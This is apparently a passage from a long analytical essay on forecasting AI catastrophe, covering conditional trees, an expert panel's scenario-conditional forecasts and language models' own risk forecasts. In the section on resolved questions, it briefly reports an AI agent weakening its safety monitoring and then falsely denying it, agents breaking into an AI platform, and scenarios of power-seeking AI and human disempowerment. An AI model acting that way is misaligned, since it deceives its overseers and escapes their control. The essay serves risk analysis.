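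This crux is unlikely to bring the two sides to a middle position. In the median case, most of the expected convergence comes from nothing being found, which would make the worried side slightly less worried. Some pairs would converge much more. In one, whose members gave the finding probabilities of 1% and 55%, learning the answer would remove an expected 23% of their disagreement. Other pairs would end up further apart, partly because the worried participants disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that an evaluator had caught the problem in time.

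It is unclear how far to trust such conditional forecasts, and nobody has yet tested how accurately people predict what would change their minds. After ten minutes' thought, the worried participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe, given two escalating AI disasters, was 37%. After about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The worried participants also mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered them substantially during the study because policymakers had started to take notice.

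### Building a conditional tree

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe a more systematic way to find cruxes. A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network whose branches are the possible answers to a series of questions, with a forecast of the distant event at the end of each branch. The institute built one for human extinction from AI by 2100, defined as in the tournament, in four stages:

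1. **Generate.** In interviews of about an hour, 21 experts and three superforecasters gave their probability of extinction and named events that would change it a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. They then supposed that one of these had happened by 2030, say, gave a new forecast, and looked for the next warning sign, perhaps by 2050, and then by 2070.
2. **Write.** A separate team turned the ideas into 75 questions with thresholds and dates.
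3. **Rank.** Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The institute used their answers, along with its colleagues' guesses at what worried experts would say, to choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 mostly worried experts each answered a random selection.
4. **Chain.** For four leading questions there are 16 combinations of yes and no. Seven superforecasters gave a probability for each combination and a forecast of extinction if it came about.

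The table shows the top questions from the ranking stage. The multiplier is the average factor by which a yes answer would change a person's forecast of extinction. The value is the question's average value as a percentage of an oracle's.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Multiplier | Value | Experts: chance | Multiplier | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
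| Leading laboratory's AI behaves deceptively by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 1.0% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.9% |
| Panel judges extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap by 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| Developers try to disable an AI after it seeks power by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| AI kills over a million people unintentionally by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6% | 23 | 6.3% | – | – | – |
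| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.4% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.7% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. That comparison is reasonably firm, but the ranking within the table is not, because one person's answer can determine where a question ranks. Administrative disempowerment came top for 2030 among the superforecasters because one of them gave it a 0.5% chance and would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. By the averaging rule, this scenario accounted for half of that person's total risk estimate. Their answer was worth 25% of an oracle, and without it the group's average would have been about 0.5% instead of 3.6%. The multiplier of 13 also comes mostly from that person's answer.

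The chaining stage matters because warning signs overlap. Multiplying the superforecasters' separate factors for disempowerment, pathogens, a million deaths and power-seeking gives an increase of about 1,400 times, which would push a forecast of 0.25% far above 100%. When the superforecasters considered all four together, the increase was 10.7 times. Part of the gap comes from extreme individual answers, which inflate the separate factors, and part comes from counting the same bad news more than once. Their average forecast at the chaining stage was 0.94%, which would rise to about 10% if all four questions resolved yes and fall to about 0.3% if all four resolved no.

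People who don't accept a tree's numbers can still reuse its structure and fill in their own probabilities, as the forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests. The institute made four of the questions public, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs each with the extinction question. The same four appear in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, a prediction market with almost no trading. In a copy of the market from May 2026, extinction has a 34% chance if administrative disempowerment happens before 2030 and 8% if it does not.

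The averaging rule implies that the market's prices cannot all be right. The market puts extinction at 45% if developers shut down an AI for seeking power and 13% if they do not, so the overall probability is at least 13%. It also puts extinction at 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it does not, so the overall probability is at most 13%. Both pairs can hold only if revenue is certain to keep doubling and the shutdown is certain not to happen. Anyone who writes down several cruxes can check their own numbers the same way.

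### What has happened by December 2026

Most of these questions stay open until the end of 2030 or later, but some have resolved or nearly resolved. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. By any ordinary reading this has happened, since AI has solved problems that mathematicians had left open. Neither group expected this to change its forecast of existential catastrophe much. If AI did solve such problems, the median forecast was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

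The conditional-tree question about deception has probably resolved yes as well. It can resolve yes if a top laboratory publicly reports that its own state-of-the-art system engaged in deceptive behaviour "or something equivalent". In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be benign, which leaves some room for argument, but the question's wording doesn't require bad intentions or harm.

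The question on power-seeking is harder to judge. It lists qualifying behaviours, including unauthorised replication, taking control of a bank account and "hacking/cyber attacks", and OpenAI agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the last of these. But the developers must also try to "disable or destroy" the system in response, and it is unclear whether stopping the agents that misbehaved, or pausing a model and later resuming its use, would be enough. The answer is already yes on a generous reading, but a strict reading would require the developers to retire the model.

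When a question resolves yes, a forecaster should consider the details of what happened, not simply adopt the probability they wrote down in advance for that outcome. That probability was an average over every way the question might resolve yes, from a technicality to a narrow escape, and sceptics may have expected mostly technicalities.

The evaluator's finding has a stricter test, because someone has to conclude that models have all three abilities, and a break-in alone does not show that. In February, before the July incident, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the relevant capabilities were still too weak for loss of control. One sceptic had already pointed out that models could have the three abilities so weakly that the answer would be "Yes, but only barely".

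The question "Administrative disempowerment" was still open on Manifold in May 2026. It resolves yes if any of five conditions is met. For example, AI systems could keep 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election in a liberal democracy, restrict the movement of over 3% of a country's residents for three months, or block at least 1% of a population from a significant part of their money for a year. The expert who proposed the question had imagined people losing control of their lives while the authorities failed to respond properly, but the final criteria don't cover the response. They also don't require the AI to act against anyone's instructions. McCaslin and colleagues note that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 on suspicion of financial crime. If AI made such decisions and the freezes lasted a year, the question could resolve yes even though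 the banks could switch the software off at any time.

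## The 2026 expert panel: forecasts that depend on how fast AI advances

The questions in the conditional trees were about single events, such as developers shutting down an AI that had sought power. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel for forecasts that depend on how capable AI in general becomes by the end of 2030. The panel has answered regular surveys since June 2025.

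*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. About 40% specialise in computer science and 35% in policy, with the rest from industry and economics. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions separately. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, longer than the AI Impacts survey took but far less than the dozens of hours people spent on the 2022 tournament. The ninth survey, on catastrophic risks, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

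### Three descriptions of 2030

The panel uses three scenarios for what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional in 2025 and costs no more. Murphy and colleagues give the wording from the first survey, and the institute's summary of the ninth survey is consistent with it.

- **Slow progress.** AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans". It can review research literature as well as a good PhD student and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. But AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems".
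- **Moderate progress.** AI can be "an effective collaborator across creative, corporate, and technical arenas". It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days, and could replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI systems can compete with "the best human minds and workers" and surpass them. Autonomous researchers finish years of work in months, weeks or days. One AI agent can write a prize-winning novel, turn it into a film and negotiate the contracts, and robots can do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

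Panellists choose the scenario that fits best overall, so "rapid progress" can include a world where AI does brilliant science but robots are still clumsy, or one where AI has advanced far beyond the scenario's description.

The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years).

| Assumption about AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
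|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

According to the institute's summary, the forecasts are roughly five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. That is accurate for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 forecast is more than twelve times as high.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protections first. The panel gave a 62% chance of a much smaller AI-driven disaster by the end of 2050. It also gave an even chance that such a disaster, if it happens, comes by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance of one by then.

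A takeover that killed fewer than 10% of people would not count in the panel's forecast, so the panel's probability of permanent loss of control could be much higher than the forecast figure.

### A quarter of the probability, four-fifths of the risk

By the law of total probability, the panel's overall forecast should be a weighted average of its conditional ones, so anyone who knows all three can work out the weight. If progress is either slow or rapid, and w is the probability that it is rapid, the panel's medians for 2030 give

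0.3% = w × 1% + (1 − w) × 0.08%

so w is 0.22/0.92, or about 24%. Rapid progress then contributes 0.24 × 1%, or 0.24 percentage points, which is four-fifths of the 0.3%. Learning that progress is rapid would more than triple the forecast for 2030, while learning that it is slow would cut it by almost three-quarters.

Readers who disagree with the panel about the speed of AI can keep its conditional forecasts and change the probability of rapid progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 60% chance gets 0.63% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Even someone certain of rapid progress gets only 1%, so faster timelines alone can't explain Jurkovic's estimate of about 50% for destruction or disempowerment before the end of 2030. He must also expect much worse outcomes from very capable AI than the panel does, or be counting many outcomes in which fewer than 10% of people die.

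Experts on the economy seem to disagree in a similar way. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same three scenarios and found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they held different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, not about how soon it would arrive. The middle half of the AI specialists in that study put the probability of rapid progress between 5% and 20%. If the moderate scenario were given no weight, the panel's conditional forecasts would imply a 0.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at the 5% figure and 0.26% at the 20% figure, only a twofold difference.

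### Allowing for moderate progress

The same calculation gives a weight of 25% from the 2050 forecasts but 37.5% from the 2100 forecasts. The two weights should match, because both sets of forecasts use the same scenarios for AI in 2030.

Adding the moderate scenario can remove the conflict. In the summer of 2025 the panel gave rapid progress an average probability of 23% and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. With those weights, the overall medians are consistent with the scenario forecasts if the probability of an AI catastrophe under moderate progress is 0.10% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. Each of these lies between the slow and rapid forecasts, as expected. Rapid progress still accounts for 77% of the risk by 2030, but less than half by 2100.

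Other weights give a different answer. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress an average probability of 14%, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. With those weights, the panel's overall forecast of 0.3% would require a 0.27% risk by 2030 under moderate progress, and rapid progress would account for only 47% of the total risk. The economists may also disagree with the panel about the risk in each scenario, so this isn't an estimate of their views. But it shows that the four-fifths figure depends on moderate progress being almost as safe as slow progress until 2030.

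Panellists had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, so their 23% for rapid progress is not quite a probability. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a predicted share of votes doesn't reveal how likely someone thinks a scenario is. One panellist might answer 23% because they are sure that 2030 will be a borderline case in which 23% of colleagues vote for "rapid". Another might give the same answer because they see a 23% chance of a world so clearly transformed that everyone votes for it, and expect no such votes otherwise. Only the second panellist's answer is also their probability of rapid progress. The institute later corrected its wording.

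Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which could have raised the panellists' answers. Murphy replied that the scenario also covered any slower progress, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached it. At least in mathematics, AI has now gone well beyond the slow scenario.

### Medians need not add up

The 24% weight comes from three medians, and the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given it to another. Suppose three experts each give rapid progress a 10% chance and slow progress a 90% chance, and their probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030 are as follows.

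| | If slow | If rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.08% | 10% | 1.07% |
| Expert B | 0.02% | 1% | 0.12% |
| Expert C | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Median | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |

Each expert's numbers are consistent, and the medians match the panel's exactly. Yet the medians imply a 24% chance of rapid progress, even though all three experts put it at 10%. Analysts can avoid this by calculating each person's weight first and then taking the median. Karger and colleagues also checked whether each participant's conditional and unconditional forecasts were consistent, and invited people whose answers conflicted to revise them.

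A government also can't use the split to estimate how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. When experts imagine slow progress, they may mostly picture a world in which AI research turned out to be hard. If a treaty held back research that would otherwise have moved quickly, the risk by 2030 could be higher than 0.08% because some company or state might break the treaty, or lower because developers might use the extra years to make AI safer.

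### Where trend lines fail

The simplest way to choose a weight for rapid progress is to extend a trend. One popular measure, from METR, is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. But past progress can be a poor guide to the speed of future progress because AI is starting to automate AI research, and better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI.

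Suppose very capable AI is ten steps away, each as large as last year's progress. The table shows how long the ten steps take if each one speeds up research by a fixed percentage.

| Speed-up after each step | First two steps | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 10.0 years |
| 10% | 23 months | 6.8 years |
| 20% | 22 months | 5.0 years |
| 30% | 21 months | 4.0 years |

After two steps, the slowest and fastest cases are only three months apart, a difference that measurement noise could easily hide, but after ten steps they are six years apart. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the first two steps will be about right if nothing accelerates and badly wrong otherwise. Most of the panel's risk by 2030 seems to lie in the rapid scenario, where the straight line is least reliable.

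AI research may not accelerate, because new ideas may get harder to find and experiments take chips and time, which more AI researchers can't supply on their own. If each step makes research 20% faster but the next step takes 20% more work, the ten steps take ten years again. The dispute is therefore partly about whether AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down, and a few years of capability scores can't settle that.

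In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) looked beyond METR's measure partly because people strongly disagree about whether the trend in task length should speed up as AI improves, and the choice can lead to vastly different dates. By November the group was using several other methods to estimate when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a straight-line projection of AI's research judgement reaches that point in July or September 2027. A model that includes the feedback from AI speeding up research, fitted to METR's estimate of how much this is already happening at Anthropic, gives a median of February 2027. The results are only months apart because both methods assume that few steps remain.

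Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. They recommend monitoring that can detect sudden breaks in a trend, and note that AI companies are best placed to do it. An outside forecaster who waits for public test scores may not learn that progress is rapid until much of it has happened.

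### Estimating the risk by 2040

The panel gave forecasts for 2040 on subjects related to an AI catastrophe, but was not asked for the probability of a catastrophe by that year. In a spring survey, experts gave an average chance of 11% that by 2040 AI would have as large an impact as the rise of humans, for better or worse. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert in the ninth survey gave roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Neither forecast is a substitute for one about permanent loss of control, and in the second case the authoritarian rulers might be using AI that obeys them.

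We can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by 2040 by assuming a constant hazard from the end of 2030 to the end of 2050. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe through 2040 is then the geometric mean of the chances of avoiding it through 2030 and through 2050. With no assumption about progress, that is √(0.997 × 0.98), or 98.8%, so the probability of a catastrophe by 2040 is about 1.2%. The same method gives 3.0% if progress is rapid and 0.5% if it is slow.

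A constant hazard is hard to justify if the danger comes mainly when AI first becomes capable enough to take control. In the rapid scenario, AI reaches that point by about 2030, so people may either lose control or learn to keep it within the next few years. In the slow scenario, much of the danger would come with later systems. Suppose 80% of the added risk between 2030 and 2050 falls before the end of 2040 if progress is rapid, but only 25% if it is slow. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest values for 2040 that are consistent with the panel's forecasts for 2030 and 2050, however the risk is spread between those years.

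| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2040, constant hazard | Catastrophe by 2040, bunched hazard | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.08% to 1% |
| Rapid | 3.0% | 4.2% | 1% to 5% |
| Overall, with a 24% chance of rapid | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% to 2% |

The overall forecast hardly changes, because the higher risk under rapid progress offsets the lower risk under slow progress. But the forecast under rapid progress is now about 14 times the forecast under slow progress, compared with less than six times under a constant hazard. Anyone who uses the bunched version should therefore revise their forecast more when they learn how fast AI is advancing.

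The overall forecast does change if the timing shifts in the same direction for everyone. If very capable AI most likely arrives in the early 2030s and three-quarters of the added risk falls before the end of 2040, the panel's medians give about 1.6% by 2040. If it most likely arrives in the 2040s and only a quarter of that risk falls before the end of 2040, they give 0.7%.

The panel's median forecasts put little extra risk in the 2030s. Under rapid progress, they imply a risk of about 0.2% a year both before 2030 and between 2030 and 2050, falling to about 0.1% a year after that. The panel may expect the danger to last for decades after very capable AI arrives, or its members may have chosen round numbers for three dates without working out the yearly risk, as some forecasters in the 2022 tournament probably did.

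### How soon very capable AI will arrive

The panel's timelines come from its eighth survey, held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

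These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only around 2057. A headline date of 2050 therefore overstates the panel's confidence that AGI will arrive by then.

The panel also gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, which fits poorly with the 23% it earlier gave rapid progress by 2030. A world that fully matched the rapid scenario by the end of 2030 would almost certainly have AGI in this sense, since the scenario requires more skill at a lower price. Some of the mismatch may come from comparing an average with medians, or from the different question formats. Perhaps many panellists would also choose "rapid" as the closest match for a world well short of the description. If so, the risk in a world that fully matches the description should be higher than the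 panel's 1% by 2030.

Several prominent forecasters now expect much earlier dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg uses the term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks an ordinary person can, a less demanding standard than the panel's. Lifland and colleagues individually give chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

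Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

The researcher Ege Erdil's forecasts are closer to the panel's. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Even this comparatively cautious estimate for the next two years is as high as the panel's median probabilities of AGI by 2039, though the two milestones differ.

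Most of the panel's answers predate the mathematical results of the autumn and METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic. The panel may already have been behind in the spring. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, and METR reported 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months and that superforecasters had underestimated it even more. A weight of one quarter on rapid progress therefore looks too low now. But some people may have overcorrected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks AI that can fully take over AI research is somewhat less than 50% likely in 2027, and worries that others now treat full superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

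The disagreement about when very capable AI will arrive matters more for the 2030 forecast than for the 2040 one. If its arrival brings a 5% risk of permanent loss of control, all at that moment, then the forecast for any deadline is 5% of the chance that it has arrived by then. The arrival figures below are partly guesses, chosen to resemble three of the views above.

| Timing similar to | AI arrives by end of 2030 | AI arrives by end of 2040 | Loss of control by end of 2030 | Loss of control by end of 2040 |
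|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel | 5% | 22% | 0.25% | 1.1% |
| Erdil | 25% | 50% | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| Patel | 60% | 90% | 3% | 4.5% |

The highest forecast is twelve times the lowest for 2030 but only about four times for 2040. The gaps would be wider if AI that arrives earlier is also more dangerous, as the panel's written reasons suggest. A delay between the AI's arrival and the loss of control would lower the 2030 forecasts most. If a takeover took three years, AI that arrived in 2029 would add to the 2040 forecast but not the 2030 one.

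## Language models as forecasters of the risk

Experts on a panel will answer only a limited number of questions, and only occasionally, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can answer hundreds every week. Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has collected language models' forecasts on a public dashboard.

### Four models and their median

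AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. It includes at most one model from each family. At launch, the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches, then submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute takes the unweighted median of the four answers.

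The table shows the medians from 10 September 2026. The last column assumes a constant hazard between one date and the next.

| Deadline | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause | Yearly risk of AI catastrophe since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 0.29% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 0.14% |

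The forecasts imply that the yearly risk will soon rise steeply. At a constant growth rate, it would have to nearly triple each year to total 0.47% by the end of 2030. By then it would be about 0.5% a year, well above the average for the following two decades. Either the models' answers imply that the danger peaks around 2030, or the 0.01% just means "practically zero", as it may have for the superforecasters in 2022.

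The models differ from human experts mainly about AI. The models' answers imply about a 2.5% chance of catastrophe from other causes by 2050, close to the 2.2% implied by the human panel's answers. Both figures are rough because they come from subtracting the median for AI-caused catastrophe from the median for catastrophe from any cause.

The four models' forecasts of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two forecasts average 6% and neither exceeds 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agree, and Opus 5's forecast is at most a third of any of theirs.

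AIRO uses only four models, so replacing one can change the median even when there is no new evidence about the risk. For example, if a new model with a forecast of 1.5% replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median for 2050 would fall from 6% to somewhere between 3% and 3.75%. Anyone who revises a forecast because AIRO has moved should first check whether it still uses the same four models.

### Disempowerment as a separate question

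AIRO also includes a question on the probability of AI-enabled human disempowerment, which is much closer to permanent loss of control than a count of deaths is. The institute's launch announcement focuses on deaths, but the full set of forecasts is on the dashboard. The disempowerment figure there is a better starting point for forecasting loss of control than the 0.47%.

Comparing the two figures also gives a minimum probability that people lose power without a tenth of them dying. If a model gave disempowerment by the end of 2030 a 2% chance and an AI catastrophe a 0.47% chance, that minimum would be 1.53%. Before using this figure, a reader should check whether the disempowerment question also counts rule by a small group with obedient AI, or disempowerment that people can reverse.

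AIRO's forecasts of harm from misalignment incidents are less relevant to permanent loss of control, because people could recover from an incident that reaches a threshold such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

### What the factor of 1.42 means

AIRO also makes forecasts that are conditional on AI progress. In September each model forecast the highest score that any AI would have on the capabilities index on 10 March 2027, and the median answer was 176. When each model then assumed that the score would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the ensemble. This factor would raise the median probability from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

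For probabilities this small, the factor is almost the same as a likelihood ratio. A score at the 75th percentile is therefore weak evidence, because a likelihood ratio of 1.42 would raise a forecast of 10% to only 13.6%.

A score below the 75th percentile should also lower the forecast, from 0.47% to 0.40% or less. This assumes that the ensemble can be treated as one forecaster and that a higher score always means more risk. The average risk in the top quarter of possible scores is then at least 1.42 times the overall average, so that quarter accounts for at least 35.5% of the total risk. The average for the other three-quarters is therefore at most 0.86 times the overall average.

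The human panel's forecast for 2030 was about twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The experts compared two very different descriptions of 2030, while AIRO's condition is a somewhat better than expected score after six months, so the panel's ratio doesn't show that the experts consider progress more important than the models' answers suggest.

### One survey question, 241 models

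AIRO's models search the web before they answer, but Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, tested models without web search. On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the basic extinction question from the AI Impacts survey, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, gave a 90% interval for that probability, chose the most likely cause from a list of four, and briefly explained its answer. Many models can write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and Kauk asked the question five times at each reasoning setting a model offered.

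The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The AI researchers' median had been 5%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. A model could name this cause even if it made up only 40% of the model's estimate, so the 88% is not the share of the risk that comes from loss of control.

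The question doesn't specify a date by which the event must happen. If the whole 10% probability applied to the period before 2100 and was spread over time as in AIRO's forecasts, the probability would be about 0.4% by the end of 2030 and 2.7% by the end of 2040. That is a large assumption, because people could lose power earlier or later than large numbers of them would die.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (pieces of words) to 13.2% at $16. Newer models agreed with one another more than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher. Kauk raises the possibility that this agreement arises because models are beginning to know their own capabilities, but notes that shared training data or similar alignment methods would also produce it. If self-knowledge were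 the main cause, one might expect newer models to give higher estimates too, as the expensive ones do.

The answers were also noisy. With one answer per question, nearly half of the variation in Kauk's results came from the same model answering differently at the same setting. Averaging five answers cut this share to about 15%. If AIRO's models are similarly inconsistent, a week-to-week change means little unless it lasts several weeks.

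### Longer reasoning and wider intervals

The range from 3.5% to 15.8% shows how much the models disagreed with each other. The 90% intervals, which show each model's own uncertainty, were much wider than that range. The effects Kauk reports are consistent with a typical interval of roughly 2% to 30%.

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the best estimate, but it did affect the interval. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper limit was 1.5 percentage points lower with no reasoning and 2.7 points higher with the maximum. Kauk did not test why. One possible explanation is that a model without web access gets no new evidence by reasoning for longer. If its 10% comes mostly from opinions in its training data, it has that number before it starts reasoning. More reasoning can still turn up further scenarios and objections, which are grounds for being less sure of the number.

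The interval widened mostly upward, partly because a lower limit of 2% can fall by only two percentage points, while an upper limit of 30% can rise by seventy. In odds, the two limits moved by fairly similar proportions. Going from no reasoning to medium reasoning cut the odds at the lower limit by about a fifth, and going from none to the maximum raised the odds at the upper limit by about 23%.

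A wider interval should affect the estimate, because a forecaster's single probability should be the mean of the values they consider possible. But raising the upper limit from about 29% to 32% would justify increasing a 10% estimate by only about half a percentage point. Kauk's data are too imprecise to rule out an increase that small, so they don't show that the models were inconsistent.

### What agreement between models is worth

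If 241 independent forecasters all came close to 10%, that would be impressive, but these models are not independent. Their own intervals give a way to estimate how much error they share. If the errors were independent and the intervals were honest, the models' estimates should be scattered about as widely as the intervals, from roughly 2% to 30%. Measured in log odds, the actual scatter was only about half as wide. An error that all the models share does not show up as scatter, so this suggests a correlation between their errors of about 0.7. The number of independent forecasters that n correlated ones are worth is

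n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.7, 241 models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The exact figure depends on how much weight one gives the intervals, but at any correlation near 0.7, another hundred models would add almost no information.

Published opinion is the most likely source of the shared error. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities, and more models may have relied on these sources without citing them. The forecast the models agree on may therefore be roughly an average of what people have written, without showing how much those people disagree.

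AIRO has a related problem, since its models can find the human panel's forecasts online. A reader who has already factored in the panel's 0.3% shouldn't treat AIRO's 0.47% as separate evidence. The models could also find AIRO's own earlier figures, in which case the dashboard's new figures would partly reflect its old ones. The institute could measure the effect by running some models with all published risk estimates removed from their search results.

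### Parity with superforecasters

The main reason to take these forecasts seriously is that AI has become very good at ordinary forecasting. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, uses questions generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, as well as questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the results no longer showed a clear difference between the best AI systems and superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

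The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the answer.

A test with current human forecasters nevertheless gives a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, which is further evidence that adding models to an ensemble does not necessarily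 make it more accurate.

Some of language models' skill on market questions may come from copying the market price, and there is no market price worth copying for permanent loss of control. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price, and Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 of them had done worse than that price. None had reliably beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median.

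The record also comes largely from systems other than AIRO's. The top entries are mostly specialised forecasting tools, and Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models like AIRO's are about six months behind them.

Even if language models matched human forecasters on near-term questions, we still would not know which long-range forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters did about equally well on near-term questions, yet the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters'. A model could likewise do as well as people on near-term questions and still make a similarly large error on long-range ones.

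### Checking answers before the outcome is known

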